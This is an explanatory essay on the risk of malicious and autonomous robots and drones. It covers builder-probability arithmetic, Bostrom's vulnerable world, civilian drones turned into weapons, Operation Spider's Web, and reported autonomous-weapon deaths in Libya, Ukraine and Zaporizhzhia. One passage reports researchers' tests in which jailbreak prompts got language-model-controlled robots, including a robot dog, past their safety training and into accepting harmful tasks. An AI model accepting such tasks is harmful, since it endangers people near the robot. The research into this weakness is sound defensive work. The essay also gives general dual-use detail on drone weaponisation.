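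Armies openly build machines to kill people, so predicting that they will doesn't require a probability argument. The argument matters more for the private builders on the list, who have much less money and skill. Pistono and Yampolskiy also describe what a malevolent superintelligence might do, from monopolising resources to exterminating humanity. But somebody would have to build one first, and a list of people with bad motives doesn't show that any of them could.

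### The arithmetic

Suppose N people each build a robot, and each has the same probability p of making a malicious one. A given builder makes a harmless robot with probability 1 − p. If the builders act independently, the probability that all N robots are harmless is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one malicious machine is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody has measured p, but if it were 0.001, the probability of at least one malicious machine would be about 9.5% with 100 builders, 63% with 1,000, and 99.3% with 5,000. For any fixed p above zero, the probability approaches 100% as the number of builders grows.

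The expected number of malicious machines is N × p, which is one for 1,000 builders and five for 5,000. The chance of at least one malicious machine therefore rises from 63% to near certainty with only four more expected, and about 4,995 of the 5,000 builders still make something harmless. If p stays fixed, one machine in a thousand will be malicious on average, no matter how many robots people build.

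### Are the builders independent?

Real builders buy the same motors, copy the same designs and run the same AI models. Suppose all 5,000 rely on one company's control software, and its safeguards have a 50% chance of working. If they work, nobody makes a malicious machine. If they fail, p is 0.002. The average value of p is still 0.001, but the probability of at least one malicious machine falls from 99.3% to about 50%. But if the safeguards fail, the expected number of malicious machines is ten instead of five.

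The value of p can also change. If it fell to 0.0001, the probability of at least one malicious machine among 5,000 builders would be about 39%, but 50,000 builders would bring it back to 99.3%. If p halved every time the number of builders doubled, the probability would stay at about 63%. So growth makes a malicious machine certain only if p falls more slowly than N rises.

It isn't obvious whether p will rise or fall. Families who assemble a household robot from a kit are probably less dangerous than the average person who seeks out weapon designs, so p might fall as robots become ordinary. But p might rise if a killer robot takes an afternoon to build instead of a year, because more people would be willing to make one. Yampolskiy thought that very little could prevent malevolent AI until societies recognised its deliberate creation as a crime. Such a law might deter companies and some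 criminals, but it would hardly deter a cult that expects the world to end.

### From a bad intention to a successful attack

A killer robot that falls over in its maker's garage doesn't hurt anyone. The simple formula ignores such failures, and it also ignores defences. Let c be the probability that a malicious builder produces a machine capable of serious harm, and let s be the share of attacks by capable machines that defenders stop. If each builder makes one attempt, the probability of at least one successful attack is

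1 − (1 − p × c × (1 − s))^N

Suppose that p is still 0.001, that one malicious builder in five is capable, and that defenders stop nine attacks in ten.

| Builders | Malicious attempts expected | Chance of at least one attempt | Successful attacks expected | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 50,000 | 50 | almost 100% | 1 | 63% |
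| 250,000 | 250 | almost 100% | 5 | 99.3% |

With 5,000 builders, somebody will almost certainly attempt an attack, but a successful one remains unlikely. It would take fifty times as many builders, or 250,000, to make a successful attack that probable. These values, like p, are invented. If defenders stopped only half of the attacks, the chance of a success among 5,000 builders would rise to about 39%.

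s has to describe the attackers who are able to do harm. Police might stop nine attacks in ten by catching nearly all the clumsy ones, while most of the well-planned attacks succeed. Attackers' capability and the defences against them can also rise together. Pistono and Yampolskiy worry that secrecy protects people who build malevolent AI, but they admit that open-source code could let people with little technical skill turn a safe product into a dangerous one. Publishing code also lets more people find and repair its faults, and they note that people who fix software have historically outnumbered those who attack it. They don't claim to know which effect would be greater.

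Even a successful attack may do limited damage. The expected total harm is N × p × c × (1 − s) × h, where h is the average harm per success. Frey's prediction about the "psycho-bot" is a claim about h, and the argument from numbers doesn't establish how large h is. That argument is also based on the number of builders rather than the number of machines. This makes little difference for robots assembled by hand, but one malicious programmer can copy a program a million times.

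### Builders who mean well

The same formula applies to people with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, one overly optimistic member is enough to cause the harm, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

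In their example, the action's true value is −1, and each person's estimate includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. The chance that at least one person takes it is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. In one historical case, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits before him, but there were still virtually none in the wild.

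Suppose five companies each have an AI model that strangers could easily adapt for attacks. Four keep theirs private, but the fifth publishes its model because it overestimates the benefits of openness. This raises c for everyone who is malicious, even though the company itself isn't.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their information, allow for the likelihood that the most eager person is mistaken, or accept a majority vote. American microbiologists acted together in 1974, when they agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

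The principle might also have prevented good things. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have improved history, but they suggest that people may remember the successful rebels better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession against them. They intend the principle for people who act for the common good. If those people follow it, they could keep dangerous tools from a would-be killer, but a would-be killer who already has the tools won't follow it.

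### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Even one malicious machine would matter enormously if it could ruin civilisation. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

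Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something as bad, such as world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

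Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person still couldn't destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. He thinks this almost follows from the law of large numbers, provided any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do it.

The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it destroys. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, but that civilisation would probably end within a few years if the same team could make a germ that kills billions. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) argues that biotechnology might give thousands or millions of people the power to end civilisation, and offers a two-parameter model of how long civilisations survive. If each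 person had a one-in-100-million chance per year of using such power, the average wait before someone did would be about 100,000 years with a thousand people and 100 years with a million.

Ordinary armed robots are a long way from this threshold. Fifteen per cent of roughly eight billion people is 1.2 billion, so even if each malicious robot killed 1,000 people, 1.2 million of them would have to succeed. Bostrom mentions vast swarms of killer drones as a possible black ball, but he has in mind states with a strong incentive to strike first, not lone builders. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

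### Watching everyone

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people with terrible motives would help much. Nobody knows whether a future black ball technology would need one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilisation, and halving the number of such people helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one. He estimates that halving it would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

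Bostrom therefore considers a system that could stop nearly every attempt. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings as they arrived and send suspicious ones to officers, who could question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

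Such a system would have to find very rare people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would make at least 8,000 worldwide. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of people, it would flag eight million innocents, or about a thousand for every dangerous person. Officers could clear many of them with a question, but the errors would be much more serious if a state locked people up on weak evidence. Bostrom suggests that after losing a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

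The system might also be more dangerous than the people it is meant to catch. Bostrom himself warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which one government builds the system for emergencies and a later government uses it to crush dissent. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, but he leaves open whether this would work.

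Some critics treat the freedom tag as Bostrom's recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* contains some language on this point that its author, when a reader objected, conceded was sloppy. Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis gives one reason for more surveillance and stronger global government, and that other reasons may outweigh it.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the residual isn't a fixed group. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies create many of its members, so heavy surveillance could increase the number of people it is supposed to catch. In the formula, a measure that raises s might also raise p. His main example is Ye Wenjie, who turns against humanity in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional example can make this process believable but isn't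 evidence of how common it is.

Ćirković also thinks the urn is too crude a model, because technologies develop in steps and build on one another. He wants researchers to map them and find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He admits that a complete map is far off, but drones and AI agents already exist, so researchers can study them directly. They can find out who can buy the parts and software, what malicious users have done with them, and how many attacks defenders have stopped.

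## How does a civilian drone or robot become a weapon?

A drone that delivers parcels and a drone that delivers a bomb both have to carry their own power, stay level, find a destination and avoid obstacles on the way. Someone building a bomb-carrying drone can therefore buy most of its parts from the companies that supply parcel-drone makers. This shared supply chain is a good reason to expect weapons to spread along with useful robots, but it doesn't provide several things that a weapon needs.

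### What a robot needs and what a weapon adds

Any mobile robot needs power, motion, navigation, recognition and some way of deciding what to do next. Companies openly sell the hardware for power and motion, and a small electric motor works equally well in a drone carrying a camera or one carrying a warhead. Much of this hardware comes from China. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, puts China's share of the global commercial drone market at roughly 90% and says most American drone makers still depend on Chinese suppliers for batteries, motors, flight controllers and circuit boards.

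Much of the navigation software is free. The best-known example is ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot whose code anyone may read, copy and change. It keeps an aircraft level, holds its height and heading, and flies it between points on a map. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* describes it as nearly 20 years old and popular with hobbyists.

Target recognition is harder to borrow from civilian drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that machine vision lets a drone memorise an image of a target and stay locked on to it, even if the target moves. A civilian drone that films a cyclist does something similar, but it doesn't have to tell a tank from a plywood copy. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports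 the ministry's claim that its drones' software separates real equipment from decoys by comparing shape, surface and engine heat. This is the ministry's own description, not an independent test, but the use of such software suggests that decoys sometimes fool simpler software.

A parcel drone's software decides where to land and when to turn back. To become an autonomous weapon, the drone would need a rule about what to attack and a link between its software and an explosive. The link matters because an army may own thousands of remotely piloted drones that need only the right program to become autonomous. Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, recommends designing remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that nobody can make them autonomous by changing the software alone.

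CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that soldiers can turn a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, into a bomber, a scout, a radio relay or an explosive drone by changing what it carries. Ukrainian companies are also developing AI software as a separate product that works on various drones and handles recognition, navigation and the last stretch to the target, so a drone built without these abilities can gain them later.

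### How many civilian machines are there?

Nobody counts all the world's drones, but Chinese figures give some idea of the scale. Xinhua's *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (2026) reports that China's aviation authority had nearly 3.29 million drones on its register at the end of 2025, up 51% in a year. Guangdong province alone produced 6.94 million civil drones in 2024, according to the Tianhe District government's *Service platform launched for low-altitude flights* (2025). That is more than twice the number on the national register, and exports probably explain much of the difference.

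The American figures are less dramatic, and not all of them are rising. The FAA had 424,516 commercial drones registered at the end of 2025, about 24,000 more than a year earlier. It estimates that the recreational fleet shrank by 11% to 1.59 million, although a table in the same document gives 1.55 million, with a possible range from 0.41 to 1.93 million. The range is wide because hobbyists don't have to register each aircraft, so the agency surveys them about how many they fly. Imports of small drones fell by more than 70% in 2025, while the federal government was trying to reduce dependence on China.

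There are many more robots on the ground. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, an increase of 24%, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Industrial Meeting's *Professional service robot sales reached 200000 units in 2024* reports that households bought close to 20 million robots that year, mostly for chores such as cleaning floors and mowing lawns.

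Most of these machines would make useless weapons. A factory arm is usually fixed in one place, and a robot vacuum cleaner can't climb a doorstep, so the total number of robots doesn't measure how many could become weapons. Civilian robotics contributes to weapons mainly through cheap parts, free software and people who know how to use them. The machines are also becoming more autonomous. The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) lists greater autonomy through AI first.

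### Can anyone stop the software from spreading?

By 2022, commercial drones had software that let them fly through dense obstacles and lock on to particular people. Russell argued that year that once somebody adapts this software for home-made autonomous weapons, its global spread is "inevitable", because there is no practical way to stop people from copying code. He thought the only plausible countermeasure was to control the drones themselves.

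He thinks a handful of autonomous drones would pose much the same threat as a handful of piloted ones, and that either might raise the deaths in an atrocity from tens to hundreds. Autonomous drones could make assassination a bigger problem, since police would have no radio link to jam or trace. He worries most about attacks with large numbers of drones. A small terrorist group can fly only as many piloted drones as it has pilots, but autonomous drones remove that limit. He thinks swarms could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions.

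Russell is right that copying a program is easy, but somebody has to publish, sell or leak it first, and armies and arms companies have good reasons to keep their best software secret. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong a word for the spread of any particular program. The claim is more convincing for the general capability, because people who never see a military program can build a cruder one from open-source parts. *Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) concludes that the software, hardware and expertise for a minimally functioning autonomous weapon are widely available and within reach of non-state groups that want one. It describes these home-made systems as the biggest proliferation risk, but also says that they are often fragile and, individually, not game-changing.

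The swarm is more speculative. Russell writes that a million weapons, each a few centimetres across, could fit in a standard shipping container. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, or about a 4 cm cube of space per weapon, so they would fit. But he also says that an autonomous drone at the time had to be about 50 cm across to carry its processor and battery. If each drone takes up 50 × 50 × 15 cm, fewer than 1,800 fit in a container, and a million would fill about 560.

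He expected special low-power chips to make the smaller weapons possible. Better chips would help with the processor, but a drone half as long, wide and tall has only an eighth of the volume, which the battery and explosive have to share. A tiny weapon might still kill someone it touched, but it would have trouble flying far, especially against the wind.

Range limits larger drones too. In the FAA's 2025 survey, commercial pilots reported flights of 24 minutes on average, and most groups of hobbyists reported less than 20. These are typical rather than maximum flight times, but they suggest that an attacker with an ordinary small drone has to start fairly close to the target. Every kilogram of explosive shortens the flight further. The civilian drone trade doesn't supply the explosive, which is often the part most likely to draw police attention.

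Recognition errors restrict some attackers much more than others. Suppose a drone is searching for one person in a crowd of 10,000 and wrongly matches one stranger in every thousand. It will find about ten false matches and at most one true one, so an assassin who sends it at the first match will probably kill the wrong person. An army that wants to hit tanks and spare buses has the same problem. But someone who wants to kill anyone in the crowd barely needs recognition, so recognition errors would do little to prevent the atrocities Russell describes.

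If code can't be contained, Russell's case for controlling hardware depends on whether anyone would notice a large purchase. A swarm of 10,000 drones would be about 0.14% of Guangdong's drone output in 2024, far too little to show up in production figures. A single unknown customer who ordered 10,000 drones would be much easier to spot, and Russell wants manufacturers to check who their customers are. Such controls are therefore most promising against the very large swarms he fears most. He admits that there is no obvious way to stop people from making a few weapons. Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, also suggests non-proliferation, arguing that major powers won't agree to an outright ban.

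### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) used small drones to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia, including one base more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The attack is probably the best-documented use of cheap parts and free software in a major military operation.

Much of the equipment in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web was ordinary. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000. The pilots flew them over Russia's own mobile phone networks, and ArduPilot software kept them stable when the signal lagged. At the upper price, the 117 drones in the attack would have cost $117,000.

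The rest of the operation was much harder to buy. *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence*, by the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), describes how SBU agents set up a fake haulage company in Chelyabinsk, with offices near those of the FSB, Russia's security service. They bought five trucks and had the drivers carry normal cargo to make the company look real. They also smuggled in 150 drones and wooden cabins to hide them, with batteries and solar panels to keep the drones charged through the winter. The SBU developed an explosive mixture for the raid and had its best operators fly the drones.

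Planning took more than 18 months. The SBU had hoped to attack before 9 May, but its head at the time, Vasyl Maliuk, said that the Russian drivers, who didn't know what they were carrying, went on drinking binges at Easter and disappeared again over the May holidays. This delayed the attack by about a month, according to UNN's *Those Who Work in the Shadows*. Military experts and former SBU officers told UNN that even the most modern technology couldn't have replaced the agents on the ground.

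Press accounts often call the raid an AI attack. People did most of the work, though, and the evidence for the automated parts varies.

| Stage | Who or what controlled it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the bases and types of aircraft | SBU planners | Ukrainian accounts |
| Opening the cabins | A remote command | CSIS |
| Keeping the drones stable | Autopilot software | CSIS, control footage |
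| Flying towards the aircraft | Pilots, with software able to follow a set route | Control footage |
| Final approach | Pilots in most cases | Judged likely by Janes |
| Continuing after losing the signal | Software in some drones | SBU statement only |

The last two rows matter most. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, concludes that operators probably took manual control once the drones reached their target areas. The SBU says that some drones lost their signal, switched to AI and followed a planned route to their targets, where the warheads went off automatically. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web* (2025) also reports this account. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* treats it as fact that the drones could lock on and finish an attack alone. CSIS thinks AI probably helped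 the pilots aim at weak points on the aircraft, but says there is no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted strike by itself.

Even if the SBU's statement is accurate, these drones were not necessarily autonomous weapons. The SBU said they reached a "specifically designated target", which suggests that people had already chosen which aircraft to attack.

Estimates of the damage differ as well. The SBU claims it hit 41 aircraft and destroyed a third of Russia's strategic bomber fleet. Janes compared video of the attack with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, or 22 at most. Its analysts could have missed light damage, but the SBU had an interest in reporting a high number. The drones sent to a fifth base, Ukrainka, never arrived, because the munitions exploded on the way.

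Twelve aircraft is still a large return on such cheap drones. But most groups couldn't repeat the raid just by downloading ArduPilot, because they would lack the agents, the explosives and dozens of expert pilots. Autonomy could make up for a shortage of pilots, as Russell fears, but it wouldn't get a truck across a border. A group attacking a market in its own city wouldn't need the truck, though. Bombers at guarded bases in Siberia are an unusually difficult target, so the raid's complexity is a poor guide to how hard it would be to attack people nearby.

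### Robot dogs and humanoids

Several companies and armies have put guns on four-legged robots, a type also used to inspect factories and pipelines. Video of one firing may come from a demonstration, a trial or combat, and each supports a different conclusion about what the robots can do.

Companies and armies have been demonstrating armed robots for years. In October 2021 two American companies, Ghost Robotics and SWORD International, displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at an army trade show in Washington. The Chinese army showed off another in May 2024 during exercises with Cambodia. Project Ploughshares also mentions Chinese exercises in simulated city fighting that used "drone swarms and robot wolves" alongside soldiers. Such events prove that a legged robot can carry and fire a gun on ground that the organisers picked, but they don't test how well it would work against an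 enemy who shoots back.

In 2024, US Marine special forces were evaluating robot dogs fitted with a gun system from Onyx Industries. The system's software could detect and track people and vehicles, but a human operator had to decide whether to fire, so the robots were not autonomous weapons.

Ukrainian troops used robot dogs at the front in 2024 to look into trenches and buildings, not to shoot. Legs help on stairs and rubble, but on most other ground a robot with wheels or tracks can carry more weight with the same battery, which makes it a more practical base for a heavy gun.

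Humanoids are also attractive as weapons because they could, in principle, open doors, drive vehicles and fire weapons designed for people, without anyone having to redesign the weapons. *Time* reported in March 2026 that Foundation, an American start-up, had sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine, initially to support reconnaissance. This trial doesn't establish that humanoids can fight. They have to balance on two legs, and a soldier might reasonably prefer several cheap drones to one expensive robot that could fall over in mud.

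Some manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, but a customer can still attach a gun after the sale.

### Taking over somebody else's robot

Checks on customers would not stop a hijacker, who can take over a robot that someone else has bought. In 2024 several American owners of Ecovacs vacuum cleaners found that strangers had taken control of their machines and used one to shout racist abuse through its speaker. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robot dogs and humanoids that let an attacker within wireless range take complete control. A compromised robot could then infect others nearby.

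Some robots are controlled by a language model, and an attacker may be able to misuse them through carefully worded prompts, without breaking into any software. Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania demonstrated this in 2024 on three systems, including a commercial robot dog. Their prompts bypassed the models' safety training, and the models accepted harmful tasks. These were the researchers' own tests, so they show that the weakness exists but not that such attacks are widespread.

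A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner is more useful for spying than for hurting anyone. A heavy humanoid could do more damage, and a self-driving lorry much more. None of them would normally carry explosives. The greater worry is that thousands of identical machines may share one flaw, which would let an attacker take over a fleet without building the machines or placing a suspicious order. The manufacturer can fix them all with one update if it still supports the machines and their owners install the update. The kill switches that Russell proposes building into civilian drones would also need to be secure. If a manufacturer could operate them remotely, a hijacker who gained access to that system could ground every drone the company had sold.

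## Which states have autonomous weapons, and have these weapons killed people?

Dozens of states have had autonomous weapons for years. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on them, wrote in *Army of None* (2018) that at least 30 countries had human-supervised systems that could defend ships, vehicles or bases on their own. Most of these, like the Phalanx gun, shoot at rockets and missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a Verge article that dates Israel's radar-hunting Harpy to the 1980s and says it can wait over an area for up to nine hours. The Harpy's maker calls it "an autonomous weapon for all weather" on its website.

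Autonomous weapons have already killed people, at least by accident. Scharre describes a case from April 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq detected a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers readied but didn't mean to fire yet. The computer was in automatic mode and launched at once. The missiles hit a US Navy jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. If landmines also count as autonomous weapons, such weapons have killed many thousands of people.

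The recent argument is about the narrower question of whether weapons have used AI to recognise people or vehicles and then attacked them without anyone's approval. Attacks like these would be a real change. The International Committee of the Red Cross told diplomats in 2021 that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. An unsupervised drone that searches a battlefield for soldiers to attack breaks most of those limits.

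### Libya, 2020

The best-known claim that autonomous weapons have attacked people comes from a March 2021 report to the Security Council by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. A year earlier, forces loyal to the UN-backed government had broken out of Tripoli with Turkish weapons and driven back the troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and other loitering munitions, had pursued and attacked convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data link, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

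The panel didn't establish that a robot had killed people without human direction, although newspapers around the world took its statement to mean that this had happened for the first time. Its sentence lists several kinds of weapon joined by "or", so it doesn't attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. The panel described what the software allowed, but didn't say whether the operators had cut the link or whether the drones selected their own targets. The same sentence describes the weapons as having "remotely engaged" the convoys, which could mean an ordinary piloted attack.

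The report is also unclear about deaths. The Verge quoted it as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. But in the passage Rešlová reprints, the phrase seems to describe Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, since the panel says the systems suffered casualties even when their crews tracked targets optically instead of by radar. Some crew members may well have died, but the panel gives no number and names no victim. Howitzers and rocket launchers also fired in the same offensive.

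Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought it sensible to say only that someone could use the drone that way. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised machine-learning software that could respond to vehicles and people, but in 2021 its chief executive told Nikkei that the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Both claims come from the company that makes the drone, so neither is strong evidence. Kallenborn pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is choosing the target, so even a good video of the attack might not have shown which one did.

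### The "Terminator mode" test

A Ukrainian drone maker's claim, made public in June 2026, is more specific because it describes a deliberate test. New Scientist reported it after the drone maker, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He said a military unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which an AI model searched for targets, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*.

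The ten drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. The unit later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. No recording of the attacks exists, so the deaths are inferred from what the unit found afterwards. On a busy front, artillery, mines or other drones could have left the same scene.

Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication* reports that Kokhanovskyy said he was not at the test, so the only account of it is second-hand. He is also in the business of supplying drones, and other officials at the event said that the government was talking to defence companies about loosening the rules on autonomous attacks. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates it to around mid-2024, which fits his statement that it took place about two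 years earlier. But Glavnoe.in.ua places it during counteroffensive operations, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in summer 2023. He may have meant a smaller local attack.

The story is still plausible. The technology was available, and a drone maker gains little by inventing a test that killed only a few people. If the reported list of targets is complete, most of the ten drones hit nothing important. Kokhanovskyy blames legal restrictions for the lack of further work, and dev.ua cites defence industry sources who say that Ukraine forbids AI in the last stage of an attack on people. An academic whom New Scientist consulted inferred instead that the test must have shown humans to be more effective. Both explanations could be true, since Ukraine would have less reason to keep the ban if the drones had destroyed ten trucks.

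### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The best evidence so far that an autonomous weapon has killed people comes from a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, Russia launched about six small Molniya drones at a petrol station in the city, 14 km from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. The *New York Times* reported in August that the drone's own software had chosen what to attack.

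Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, which students and hobbyists can buy for $249. Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain pictures the drone used to navigate and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to recognise and attack. The likely target was the station's propane tanks.

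The code is the most important part of this evidence. A drone without an antenna might fly to a point on the map, as many missiles do, and use its camera only to stay on course. A list of targets with an instruction to attack any the drone finds is much harder to explain if a person chose the target. But the public description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, but their article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

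Accounts also differ on what the operators chose. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* says that they sent the drone to an area and left it to find something in a category it could recognise. Meduza describes an operator who programs the drone to fly towards a specific place, such as a petrol station, where it picks the final target itself. The difference could matter because the text that the CCW's experts adopted in September 2026 has an exemption for a "specific group of targets". The exemption might cover particular propane tanks that somebody had picked from a photograph, but it would not cover anything that looks like a propane tank.

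Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told the *Times* that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her wording doesn't rule out earlier cases on other fronts or with military victims. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone selected a fuel tank, or something it misidentified as one, and killed the three people when it missed.

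Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is also running tests in occupied Crimea with systems that select targets independently. No one had reported deaths from Ukraine's tests by late August.

### What the two armies use every day

Ukraine and Russia routinely use much more limited AI, mainly terminal guidance, which keeps a drone on the target its pilot has marked even if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times reports that both armies have flown drones with machine vision for about two years.

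Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It had also set manufacturers a test in which a drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The tenfold rise shows how quickly the equipment is spreading, but it does not measure accuracy, because ten times as many hits could come from ten times as many launches.

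Most accuracy figures come from people with a stake in them. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module from $150 that it says multiplies hit rates by two to five and adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone. If those figures are right, the cost per hit falls by between 40% (twice the hit rate for 20% more money) and 78% (five times the hit rate for 10% more). Bondar's 2025 CSIS study reported a larger improvement, from a success rate of 10–20% to 70–80%, which is 3.5 to eight times as high.

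Even the company's lowest figure would persuade most armies to buy. But hit rates depend on the pilot, the weather, the jamming and the target, and a skilled unit that gets the new modules first might have hit more often than others anyway. A proper comparison would count launches and hits by similar crews against similar targets, with and without the module, and neither army publishes one.

Drone warfare can be large in scale with little autonomy. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine set aside about €30 billion in 2026 to buy nine million drones, or about €3,300 per drone. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, Ukrainian officials credit drones with more than 80% of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. As far as anyone outside the two armies can tell, people chose nearly all of those targets.

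### Gaza, Iran, Sudan and the Gulf

Reports from other wars often use "AI weapon" for software that never fires anything. In Gaza, according to +972 Magazine and the *Guardian*, Israel used systems called Lavender and The Gospel to generate and rank targets, which people then approved. The Israeli army denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even on the journalists' account, these systems are not autonomous weapons, because a person authorised each attack and another system carried it out. A person who approves a long list of names in a hurry may add very little judgement, but that is an objection to how the army used its staff and software, not evidence that the weapons selected targets autonomously.

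The same distinction applies to the American war with Iran in 2026. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026) cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, within a military system called Maven, to assess intelligence and plan strikes. During the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions the strike because new American guidance on avoiding civilian harm came out a few weeks later, but offers no evidence that software chose the school.

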